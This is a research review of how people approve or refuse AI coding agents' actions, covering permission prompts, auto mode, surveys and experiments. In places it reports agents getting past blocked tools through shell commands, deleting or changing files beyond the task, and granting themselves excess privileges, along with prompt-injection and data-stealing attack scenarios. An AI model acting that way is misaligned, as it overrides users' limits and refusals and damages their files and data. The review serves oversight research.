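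Participants' eyes settled on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Activity in visual areas of the brain also declined with repetition. Both measures declined less for the changing warnings. Attention recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. The researchers had expected it to recover more for the changing warnings, but neither measure showed this. They also report from the eye data that recovery shrank over the week, but their statistic (χ² = 2.64 with one degree of freedom) is below 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level.

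Because people in a scanner are not trying to get work done, a second experiment followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw about five permission warnings a day. People who saw unchanging warnings heeded them substantially less as the weeks passed. Among people who saw the changing versions, the decline was slower, and they still heeded the warnings at a high rate at the end.

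The group's earlier work found the same advantage. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) showed it in brain scans and mouse movements, and *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) showed that it lasted through a five-day experiment. Largely the same people ran all these studies, so they are weaker evidence than independent replications. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón, who were outside the group, provided some support in a 2007 laboratory study, where people ignored a warning less often in risky situations if its buttons changed position.

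Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013), cited by Vance and colleagues, showed people the same dialog repeatedly and then changed its message. Only 14% noticed the change at once. This result is perhaps more worrying for agents, because developers see permission prompts all day, with the same frame around a different command each time.

Changing the frame might make the developer look again, but it would do less for the owner of the family photographs, because he cannot read the command. He needs a prompt that states the consequence, as in the redesign that Felt and colleagues proposed.

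### From a fixed permission to a request written during the task

An Android permission names a resource and means the same thing in every app, so other people can study it in advance. In Felt and colleagues' survey, 71% of respondents said they had read reviews before their last installation, and the researchers hoped that a few expert reviewers could protect everyone else. An agent, by contrast, may write a command for one task on one computer, and nobody will have reviewed it before the prompt appears.

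An agent's prompt appears during a task the user knows about, whereas Android's permission list appeared before the user had tried the app. Knowing the task should help, but it also gives the user more to judge. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, note that developers must assess both what a command will do and whether it fits the task they delegated.

Browser warnings and agent prompts also differ in how users should usually respond. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were true, so users were almost always right to leave the site, and a 9% click-through rate was a success. Most of an agent's requests are harmless, so an agent would be useless if its user approved only 9% of them. An ordinary permission prompt is more like the Android list, which appeared with nearly every app whether or not anything was wrong. A prompt that appears only after an automated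 review finds a problem would be more like the browser warning, so the encouraging browser figures apply more to that design.

Even a rare and well-designed prompt doesn't help if the evidence needed to judge the action is in earlier steps, as in the invoice example. Hossain and colleagues consider this the problem that agents add to those already seen on phones and browsers.

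## Records of developers approving agents' actions

Like the browser telemetry, the usage data Anthropic publishes for Claude Code record what people clicked, but not what they had read or whether the action they allowed did any harm. Public reports of damaged files describe the harm but leave out approvals that turned out well.

### Approved prompts and rejected plans

In March 2026, Anthropic put the approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts at 93%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate had risen to 97% by August, while users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented. Anthropic infers that many people approve commands by reflex and look at plans more closely.

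The 97% approval rate alone is poor evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one request in 500 were harmful, as in the earlier example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of them, more than Claude Code's users do. To judge whether users are careful, we would need to know which requests are in the 3% they refuse, and Anthropic doesn't report that. The rise since March could mean that users became less attentive or that the agent proposed fewer bad commands.

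A user who rejects a plan may be asking for a revision, since users who send the agent back to keep planning usually still want the task done. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Devin, another coding agent, where users can attach comments or changes to a plan under review.

Plans also give people more to object to. Suppose a user objects to each step of a plan 3% of the time, the same rate as for a single prompt, and each objection is independent of the others. The user would then raise at least one objection to 26% of ten-step plans and 39% of sixteen-step plans. The gap could arise even if people paid no extra attention to plans.

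Users may also care more about the choices a plan contains. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model classified the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed about 70% of planning decisions to the person, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which commands to run. A developer who leaves those choices to the agent has little reason to contest a command unless it looks dangerous. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review.

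### Ways around the prompt

The approval rate covers only the prompts that people saw. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let the agent run certain Bash shell commands without a prompt. That share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% who had a rule for an interpreter, such as `Bash(python:*)`. An interpreter runs any program in its language, so this rule lets the agent delete files or upload data with a few lines of Python. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; otherwise, about half did.

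Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a Bash command. The click exempts only that command, so the 62% figure overstates how many people turned off prompts altogether. The share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, 25%, is a better measure. Some of those sessions may have run in a sandbox, where the agent could do little damage.

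Avoiding prompts in these ways affects the 97% approval rate. When people exempt routine commands, a larger share of the remaining prompts should be for unusual ones. When the least cautious users switch to bypass mode, the people still answering prompts should be more careful on average. Both changes should raise the refusal rate, yet it was only 3%, which gives some support to Anthropic's suspicion that people approve prompts reflexively.

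### What changes with experience

New users of Claude Code approve more actions by hand than experienced users do. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (each running from the user's message until the agent stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

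Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action before it runs to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same data less favourably, as experienced users granting more freedom without intervening much more often. Interruptions could also rise even if people paid less attention, because once the approval prompts are gone, users can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead.

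None of the common reasons Anthropic lists for interrupting an agent is specifically about danger. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The comparison also doesn't follow the same people over time. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

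The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked more often than people interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and only 11% were to request approval.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls from software that other organisations had built on its models. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. About 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This low rate makes light supervision more reasonable, though it still amounts to about 8,000 calls. A model made these estimates from single calls, without seeing the rest of the session, and could not detect human checks that happened elsewhere.

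Some Claude Code users are not developers. Anthropic inferred users' occupations from their sessions and found that people outside software achieved verifiable success in 26% of sessions, compared with 30% for software workers. The approval figures don't separate these groups, so they can't show whether developers answer prompts differently from other users.

### Reports of damaged files

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing that it had caused harm.

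User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the agent had automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. Some reports involved both problems.

Failures elsewhere were more common. The model contributed to the failure in 168 reports, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive, and the program around the model contributed in 218. In 77 reports, the agent got past a restriction on one tool by using a shell command instead, so it could read a file with `cat` even though the user had blocked the file-reading tool. In 28 reports, an instruction from the user had dropped out of the conversation, as LatestLY described in the case of Summer Yue's inbox.

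These counts don't measure how dangerous automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions ran that way without causing damage. Automatic approval appears in 28% of the reports, and 25% of Claude Code's sessions started in bypass mode. These figures cover different products and periods, but they illustrate the problem. If a quarter of all sessions ran without prompts, about a quarter of the damage would occur in them even if prompts prevented nothing.

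Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. A family that lost its photographs would be unlikely to post there. Users could not fully recover their files in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known. Most users who discovered the harm did so immediately. Among cases where it was known whether the affected person had noticed the harm, 10% found out later and 8% remained unaware.

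### A command that only names a file

Zhong and colleagues use `python3 setup.py` as an example of a prompt that looks routine but gives almost no information about the action. The command makes Python run whatever program is in the file `setup.py`. That program may install a package in one project and erase the settings in another, but the prompt would be identical. Even someone who knows the shell perfectly can't judge the action from this text, whereas the photo command at least showed the name pattern and `-delete`.

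A developer can read the file that a command runs, but that file may start other scripts or download more code. The agent may also have edited the file since she last read it. To approve the command safely, she needs to know what all of this code will do on her computer.

Zhong and colleagues built 11 small projects in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. In one, a setup script replaced the project's configuration with default settings. In another, a code-checking tool whose own source code was unavailable deleted source files. Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten projects. In the eleventh, it took the program apart, found the problem and asked the user.

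They then ran Claude Code with YoloFS, an experimental filesystem that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent received a list of the files that had changed. It recognised the damage and reversed it in eight projects. In the other three, including the one with the setup script, it mistook the changes for a normal part of the job. The real files were still intact, and a user could have rejected the changes. But no users took part, so the test doesn't show whether a person would have noticed what the agent missed.

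With this design, the photo owner could open the listed pictures before the deletion became final and find those from the other birthday party. But no filesystem can undo an agent's reading of a password or sending of an email. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files, and its prompt names the file instead of the command.

### Letting a second model decide

Anthropic released auto mode, its version of automated review, as a preview on 24 March 2026, and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans from 14 August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that version 2.1.283 extended this default to every plan.

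The main argument for the change is that a prompt offers little protection if people approve it unread, whereas a model can check the hundredth command as carefully as the first. Auto mode also suspends the broadest standing rules, so a Python command that the user had exempted is reviewed again. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing. The agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and the reviewing model blocked the command. Comparing the command with the request was enough to reveal the problem, but a developer in a hurry could easily miss it.

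Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, meaning harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

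These sessions were not assigned to a mode at random. Auto mode was still optional, and people may have kept manual approval for riskier work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes a Gusto engineer who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when the agent is working on live systems. If many people did the same, serious harm would be more common in manual sessions even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

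The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode, and Anthropic doesn't give those numbers. Only the 6.3% and 2.4% in this table are real.

| Mode | All sessions | Flagged sessions | Flagged sessions with serious harm | Number with serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 100,000 | 1,000 | 6.3% | 63 |
| Auto mode | 100,000 | 3,000 | 2.4% | 72 |

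If the systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, auto mode would produce more harm despite its lower percentage. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoids this problem by showing people and the reviewing model the same commands, but it has other limits.

### How far outsiders have checked it

Anthropic benefits commercially when its agents run longer without stopping, and it produced most of the data on auto mode. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation.

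Two outside companies have tested auto mode for Anthropic. One of them, Apollo Research, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of them to improve the reviewing model. On a second set, which Anthropic never received, the improved model caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

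Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of its attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so the reviewing model had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The results for OpenAI's Codex are clearer evidence for automated review, since attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own automated review switched on.

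Auto mode is harder to study without Anthropic's cooperation. *Ajar* (2026) notes that its source is unreleased and that it runs only inside Claude Code. To test it, the researchers used the agent's background instructions to make the agent propose particular calls. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented. This makes sense if the reviewing model treats an explicit request as permission, but it also means the protection depends heavily on what the user has typed.

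### Recognising danger and recognising permission

A reviewing model, like a person, can have trouble telling what `python3 setup.py` will do. In the March design, the model received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. It could therefore read the code in `setup.py` if the agent had written the file, but not if the file had come with a downloaded project.

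Willison describes an attack that exploits this kind of gap. A package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests, and the program that fetches them steals data. Each command looks like an ordinary part of testing, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop the attack. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes giving the reviewing model more information. The system runs the command first, reports its effects to the model, and keeps the result only if the model approves.

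More information about the command would still not show what the user wants. Auto mode missed nine of the 52 real cases of overreach in Anthropic's test set. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the model treated this as permission to force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. The model could make the same mistake when the user had earlier approved a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

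By Faden and Beauchamp's standard, nobody authorised the force-push. The user knew what she meant by "clean up", so she could have said at once whether it covered the force-push. Some of the 52 actions are in the set because an employee refused them, so people do stop some overreach at the prompt. When auto mode recognises that an action is dangerous and finds no permission for it, it blocks the action, and the agent either looks for a safer way or asks the user. If the model wrongly concludes that the user gave permission, the user is not asked.

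Willison would rather not depend on a model's judgement at all. In March, he objected that such checks are non-deterministic, so the same action may get a different answer next time, and argued for a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. But Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox blocked legitimate work or failed to protect files inside it, and repeated requests to leave the sandbox led some users to switch it off. A sandbox also can't distinguish a wanted email from an unwanted one if the task requires access to email.

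### Advice to review by hand

Whether auto mode is an improvement depends on what the user would otherwise have done. Anthropic conceded that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt. In March it described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still recommended that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But for the quarter of sessions that started in bypass mode, a reviewer that misses 17% of overreach is much better than none.

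Some of Vorwerck's interviewees require human approval for messages to other people instead of changes to live systems. An engineer at Nuro checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and a manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. Few of these messages would be dangerous, so a model that checks for danger would let most of them through, even though they go out in the sender's name.

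On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that from the following week, auto mode would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The announcement doesn't list the apps, but the company's desktop app includes Cowork, which Anthropic introduced in *Cowork* as a tool for "anyone—not just developers". The safety data published with the announcement come only from Claude Code.

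Non-technical users may lose less from the change, because they could rarely judge a command. Auto mode would probably stop the photo deletion, but it couldn't tell from the file names which pictures the family wanted to keep. The advice to review important changes by hand only helps users who can judge them. The photo owner could check a list of pictures or the recipient of an email, but if he turned off automated review and the app showed him a `find` command, he would be no better protected than before.

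## What developers and other users say about how they decide

Usage records show that people approve most prompts, but not what they are thinking when they do. Between June and August 2026, Salerno and colleagues asked 18 software practitioners who use agents such as Claude Code and Codex about this in interviews, then surveyed 115 practitioners to see whether they recognised the same habits. The 107 who had noticed an agent asking for permission, or weren't sure whether they had, went on to the questions about permissions.

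Of the 107 people, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. People could choose more than one answer, so these groups overlap. Some read only part of the request, with 31.8% checking which file it names and 25.2% looking at the command or title.

### The cues developers use

Developers rarely work out everything a command will do. According to Salerno and colleagues, developers instead judge a request by its scope, risk, familiarity, and fit with the task, and by the environment the agent is running in.

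In the survey, 81.3% of practitioners were more willing to approve access when its scope, meaning how much the agent could reach, was clearly limited. Several interviewees wanted the agent to stay inside one folder. People judged risk largely by the type of action. Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more comfortable with read-only access, while 76.6% examined requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely. Many would never grant access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrative control of the computer (56.1%), and 58.9% would never grant access to email, which a consumer agent needs to tidy an inbox, or other personal information.

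A request that didn't match the task made 67.3% of respondents less likely to approve it. But people can notice a mismatch this way only when the agent asks for approval, and an agent with broad permission may not ask. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the task didn't include.

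Most people (82.2%) were more willing to approve actions in an isolated environment. Good experience with a tool, or the tool's reputation, made 57.0% of people more willing to grant permission, which may be reasonable. But 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then kept seeing similar requests: "So after that, I stopped caring". Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference.

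These shortcuts are sensible under the earlier rule for when a prompt is worth reading, because a narrow scope or an isolated environment limits the possible loss, and a request that doesn't fit the task is more likely to be bad. But the cues depend on what the prompt displays. The command `python3 setup.py` mentions neither writing nor deleting, so it wouldn't prompt the extra scrutiny that 76.6% described. An agent's reading can also cause harm, as in the invoice example, where the agent picked up hidden instructions from a vendor's note. Checking whether the request fits the task would mislead the owner of the family photographs, because removing duplicates is a reasonable way to free space.

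Users who refuse a request can't always tell whether the agent has respected the refusal. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A person who refuses access to a password file may also want the agent to stop looking for the password elsewhere.

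### Stated care and actual care

The survey respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts, Reddit, LinkedIn and similar channels. People with strong opinions about permissions were probably more likely to take part. The answer options came from the interviews, so the survey is better at showing that other practitioners recognise a habit than at measuring how common it is.

The answers changed with the wording of the question. Of the 107 respondents, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions in general, while 47.7% said they read requests carefully. So at least 24 people said they paid close attention but did not say they read carefully. Some of them may think that checking the file name is enough.

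Even careful readers would approve most requests, so these answers are compatible with the approval rates Anthropic reported for Claude Code, 93% in March 2026 and 97% by August. But people may not read as carefully as they say. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study of code review in which developers' behaviour differed from their stated intentions. Admissions of carelessness are more believable, because people have little reason to invent them. If anything, the figure of 33.6% for those who said they had grown less careful is probably too low.

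Claims of understanding need similar caution. In the survey, 73.0% of the 115 respondents said they fully understood what their agents did, whereas almost half of the interviewees described only partial understanding or none. The two groups were different people, and the interviewees also had to explain themselves, which makes gaps in understanding harder to overlook. Of the survey respondents, 62.6% had doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed, so at least 41 people reported both full understanding and doubt. Those answers can be consistent, since someone who knows how agents work has good reason to check what they report.

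Self-reports reveal people's reasons much better than usage logs do. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something, read none of the generated code, and shipped it because it worked in a test. Another said they approved requests without much thought when in a rush. A log would record the quick approval but not the time pressure. If time pressure is the cause, showing fewer prompts may help more than making them clearer.

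### Git, backups and sandboxes

One interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study relied on backups and Git, a program that stores earlier versions of a project, to recover from mistakes. The interviewee still questioned deletion requests and preferred to do any justified deletion by hand. Three others paid less attention to requests when the agent was working in a controlled environment.

These supports are limited, and non-technical users often lack them. The survey covered only software practitioners, so the last column below is inferred from the products and examples described earlier.

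| Support | What it lets a developer do | What it leaves exposed | What a non-technical user usually has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git | Approve an edit and restore the old version later | Files that were never stored in Git | At best, the version history of some documents |
| Backups | Recover deleted files | Work done since the last backup | Perhaps a phone or cloud backup, but a synced folder can spread a deletion |
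| Sandbox | Let the agent fail without reaching the rest of the computer | Anything the agent may do outside it, such as sending email | Whatever the product provides, often with no way to check it |

Git is probably the support that non-technical users most often lack. Some cloud services keep deleted files for a while, but the user has to notice the loss in time. A developer may also have automated tests, colleagues who review her changes, and safeguards set up by her employer, none of which the photo owner has at home.

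Salerno and colleagues recommend telling users in the prompt whether an action can be undone and how. That would help the photo owner more than the developer, who often already knows.

Many practitioners refuse to give agents any access to email, perhaps partly because a sent email is hard to take back. Privacy could explain the refusal just as well, since the survey groups email with other personal information.

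### Oversight before and after the prompt

Permission prompts are a small part of how developers supervise agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and identified four forms of oversight.

- A priori control means setting limits before giving the agent a task, for example with a list of things it must never delete. Some developers spent a long time on this, while others kept the default settings.
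- Co-planning means agreeing on an approach with the agent. Developers revised its plans, divided large tasks into small ones and sometimes wrote a key piece of code themselves.
- Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and stepping in when necessary. The interviewees rarely did this.
- Post hoc review means checking the result. They talked about this more than any other form.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small tasks explain the lack of monitoring, because the agent finished them quickly and the results were easy to check. In Salerno and colleagues' survey a year later, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. Both findings can be true if people step in when something looks wrong but don't watch continuously. The samples also differ. Of the 17 people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most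 had generous computing budgets and early access to new tools.

The interviews help explain why users of Claude Code reject far more plans than commands. Developers worked on plans early to avoid reviewing and repairing code later. Several then treated the approved plan as a reliable description of what the agent had done. One said they didn't care what happened in between and "just look at the plan". This saves a lot of reading, but an agent can depart from its plan, and developers who carefully reviewed only the plan would then know little about the result.

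Developers used other shortcuts when reviewing finished work. They took passing tests as proof that code was correct, and skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was content to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. As in the permission survey, how closely people looked depended on the consequences.

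When the work was unfamiliar, developers trusted the agent because they had little choice. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted to being no judge of Go. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed. Such agreement is weaker evidence if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

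A non-technical user is nearly always in this position. The photo owner can read the plan, skim the agent's summary and trust it, but he can't read the code instead.

### Requests for personal data

The best evidence about people who don't work in software concerns what data they let an agent share. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant imagined training a personal assistant and made 20 decisions about sharing data for tasks such as booking travel or managing money. The options were to share the data every time, share it this once, refuse this once or never share it. In five of the 20 decisions, the agent asked for some data that the task didn't need.

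Almost all participants (97.0%) shared unnecessary data at least once, and 91.1% withheld data that the task required at least once. People withheld their Social Security number in about 46% of the cases where a task needed it, but shared their "workspace name", a term from the messaging service Slack, in 88.9% of the cases where it wasn't needed. They recognised the Social Security number as sensitive but may not have known what a workspace name was for. This supports the earlier prediction that non-technical users judge familiar personal matters better than details of how software works, although oversharing a workspace name usually does little harm.

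Participants also said which data they thought each task needed. They shared unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, and still shared it about 38% of the time when they correctly saw that it didn't. Wu and colleagues conclude that many people believe the agent even when it is wrong.

The researchers asked participants about privacy beforehand and warned them at every decision that the agent might collect too much, which should have made them unusually careful. But nobody's real data was at risk, and the vignettes didn't include the pressure of finishing a task. The sample wasn't selected for technical skill, though it may have included some programmers, and the reported comparisons cover age, education, sex and familiarity with AI, but not occupation. People who knew AI better and used it more were more willing to share data.

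The researchers used these answers to build a model that predicts a person's future permission decisions, and its predictions matched what people chose 85.1% of the time. If someone shares too much because a request is confusing, a system that learns from those choices may also share too much on their behalf. Salerno and colleagues raise the same problem about repeated approvals, and it could be worse for users who never understood the original request.

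### An email sent without a preview

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 students used an actual agent, OpenClaw, rather than responding to a vignette about sharing data. They used it for five everyday tasks, including finding a payment deadline, planning a schedule and emailing a professor. The students studied computer science, so they were technical users, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent before.

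OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the participants first, and all 20 named this as the riskiest part of the task. On a five-point scale, participants rated their wish to be asked before the agent acted at an average of 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. One student had told the agent to send the message once it was written but still thought a person should review it first, in case context needed to be added or removed.

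Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", which is users' regret about what the agent did without permission, even when it did the job well. But the email task also had the lowest rating for success (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the other tasks), so some of the discomfort may have come from the quality of the message. Sending the email was also both irreversible and visible to another person, so the study can't separate the effects of these two factors.

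The students were less concerned about being asked first when the agent checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit. The stakes were higher, but they could still check the file before handing it in. Eight students were surprised, however, that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder without telling them. The file was harmless and easy to delete, but they hadn't expected the agent to create one.

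Non-technical users may well react in the same way, because anyone who has sent an email can understand what it means for an agent to send one. They can judge a preview of this kind of action, but not a preview of a `find` command.

### Experts checking an AI's marks

Some people outside software know the subject of the agent's work very well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked twelve people with marking experience, half psychologists and half computer scientists, to check grades an AI had given to student tests. The participants then designed their own interfaces on paper in four workshops.

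Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Most started by marking every answer themselves and comparing their grade with the AI's. All four groups found this inefficient, and several people felt frustrated, bored or useless. They later preferred to focus on cases where a mistake would matter, such as a student who had narrowly failed, or where the AI was likely to be wrong.

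In the discussions, participants expressed a need to understand their own role and how the AI reached its decisions, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with other people or with the AI. All four groups designed ways to sort or filter the answers so that a reviewer could find the important ones. Two groups left out an accept-or-reject choice for each test because it would encourage people to mark everything again. One psychologist wanted to begin "where they need me most", with the AI's least certain grades.

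This suggests that the photo owner could more usefully check the pairs of pictures that the agent rated as its least certain duplicates than approve a command. That depends on the agent's confidence ratings being reliable, and an agent that compares only file names might give high ratings to pictures that are not duplicates.

The workshops produced ideas but didn't test whether the new interfaces helped people find more errors. Some requests could make oversight worse. For example, participants wanted the AI to behave like a colleague, but Faas and colleagues warn that a more human-like AI might bias the person checking it. Marking also gives reviewers more time to reconsider than most agent tasks do, since they can set a test aside and return to it before the grades are final.

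### The missing interviews

There seem to be no published interviews with non-programmers about how they decide whether to approve a coding or desktop agent's actions. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study of simulated users of coding agents, six of the 16 participants worked in non-technical roles, but the researchers asked them about the simulation. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) reports interviews with engineers, designers and product managers, mainly about workflow and teamwork. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) offers these users advice but does not study how they make decisions.

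*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analyses first-hand accounts posted by OpenClaw users. These users worried mainly about what the agent could access, and they decided this when they installed it rather than during each task. One was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". Another ran the agent on a rented server to keep it away from personal files. Doing so takes some technical skill, so the posts don't show what people without that skill would do. People who accept the default settings may also have little reason to post about them.

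The closest comparison between developers and other users is a survey about code, *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026). Its 162 respondents, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals, create software by describing it to an AI and mostly judge the result by running it. All three groups had similar opinions of the code's strengths and weaknesses. But about 45% of professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who said they never do were non-developers. Less experienced people also had more trouble understanding the code when something went wrong, and relied more on asking the AI to try again.

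People classified themselves, so the groups were less distinct than they look. Of the 96 people whose earlier answers could be matched, 26% had chosen a different group about four weeks before, though only one had moved between non-developer and professional. The answers are also self-reports about checking code, which is a different decision from approving an action. Still, they suggest that warning about mistakes will achieve little by itself for non-technical users, who already expect mistakes but lack a way to find them.

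## Experiments on whether people refuse a harmful or unrequested action

Two experiments from 2026 measured how often people refused actions that were dangerous or that nobody had asked for, whereas the interviews and surveys recorded what people say they do with approval requests. Anthropic's experiment used commands in coding sessions, and Yan's used everyday tasks and participants who don't work in software.

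### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, which a research vendor ran in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Approving the command did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

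The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), so their unsafe approval rate was 86.4%. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

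The testers caught 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the model missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that were hard for the model were probably hard for people too. Together, the testers and the model would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the model alone. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same command and the model missed it, that one command could account for much of the overlap between what the testers and the model missed.

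Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can explain only a few of the misses. If testers had kept refusing at the early rate, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands and still approved the other 874.

The fall may have a cause other than tiredness. Someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has some reason to expect that the next will be harmless. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One described checking a system's work until it seemed reliable and then deciding "I can offload this". Anthropic also doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others,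 for example by working faster.

### What the 13.6% leaves open

With more than a thousand testers, the 13.6% is unlikely to be off by more than about two percentage points through chance alone. The larger uncertainty is how well the test resembles ordinary work. The testers were not working in their own projects, so a command that wiped the test environment would have done them little harm. By the earlier rule for when a prompt is worth reading, they had almost no reason to read. Many participants in the repeated bank-warning experiment gave a similar explanation for clicking through. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

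It is also unclear how many of them were developers. The article calls them professional testers, but the caption of Anthropic's chart calls them "paid developers". A professional tester may not be able to read a shell command, so the figure may be too low for experienced developers.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, they were more than four times as likely to refuse the dangerous one, which would mean that some of them recognised the danger.

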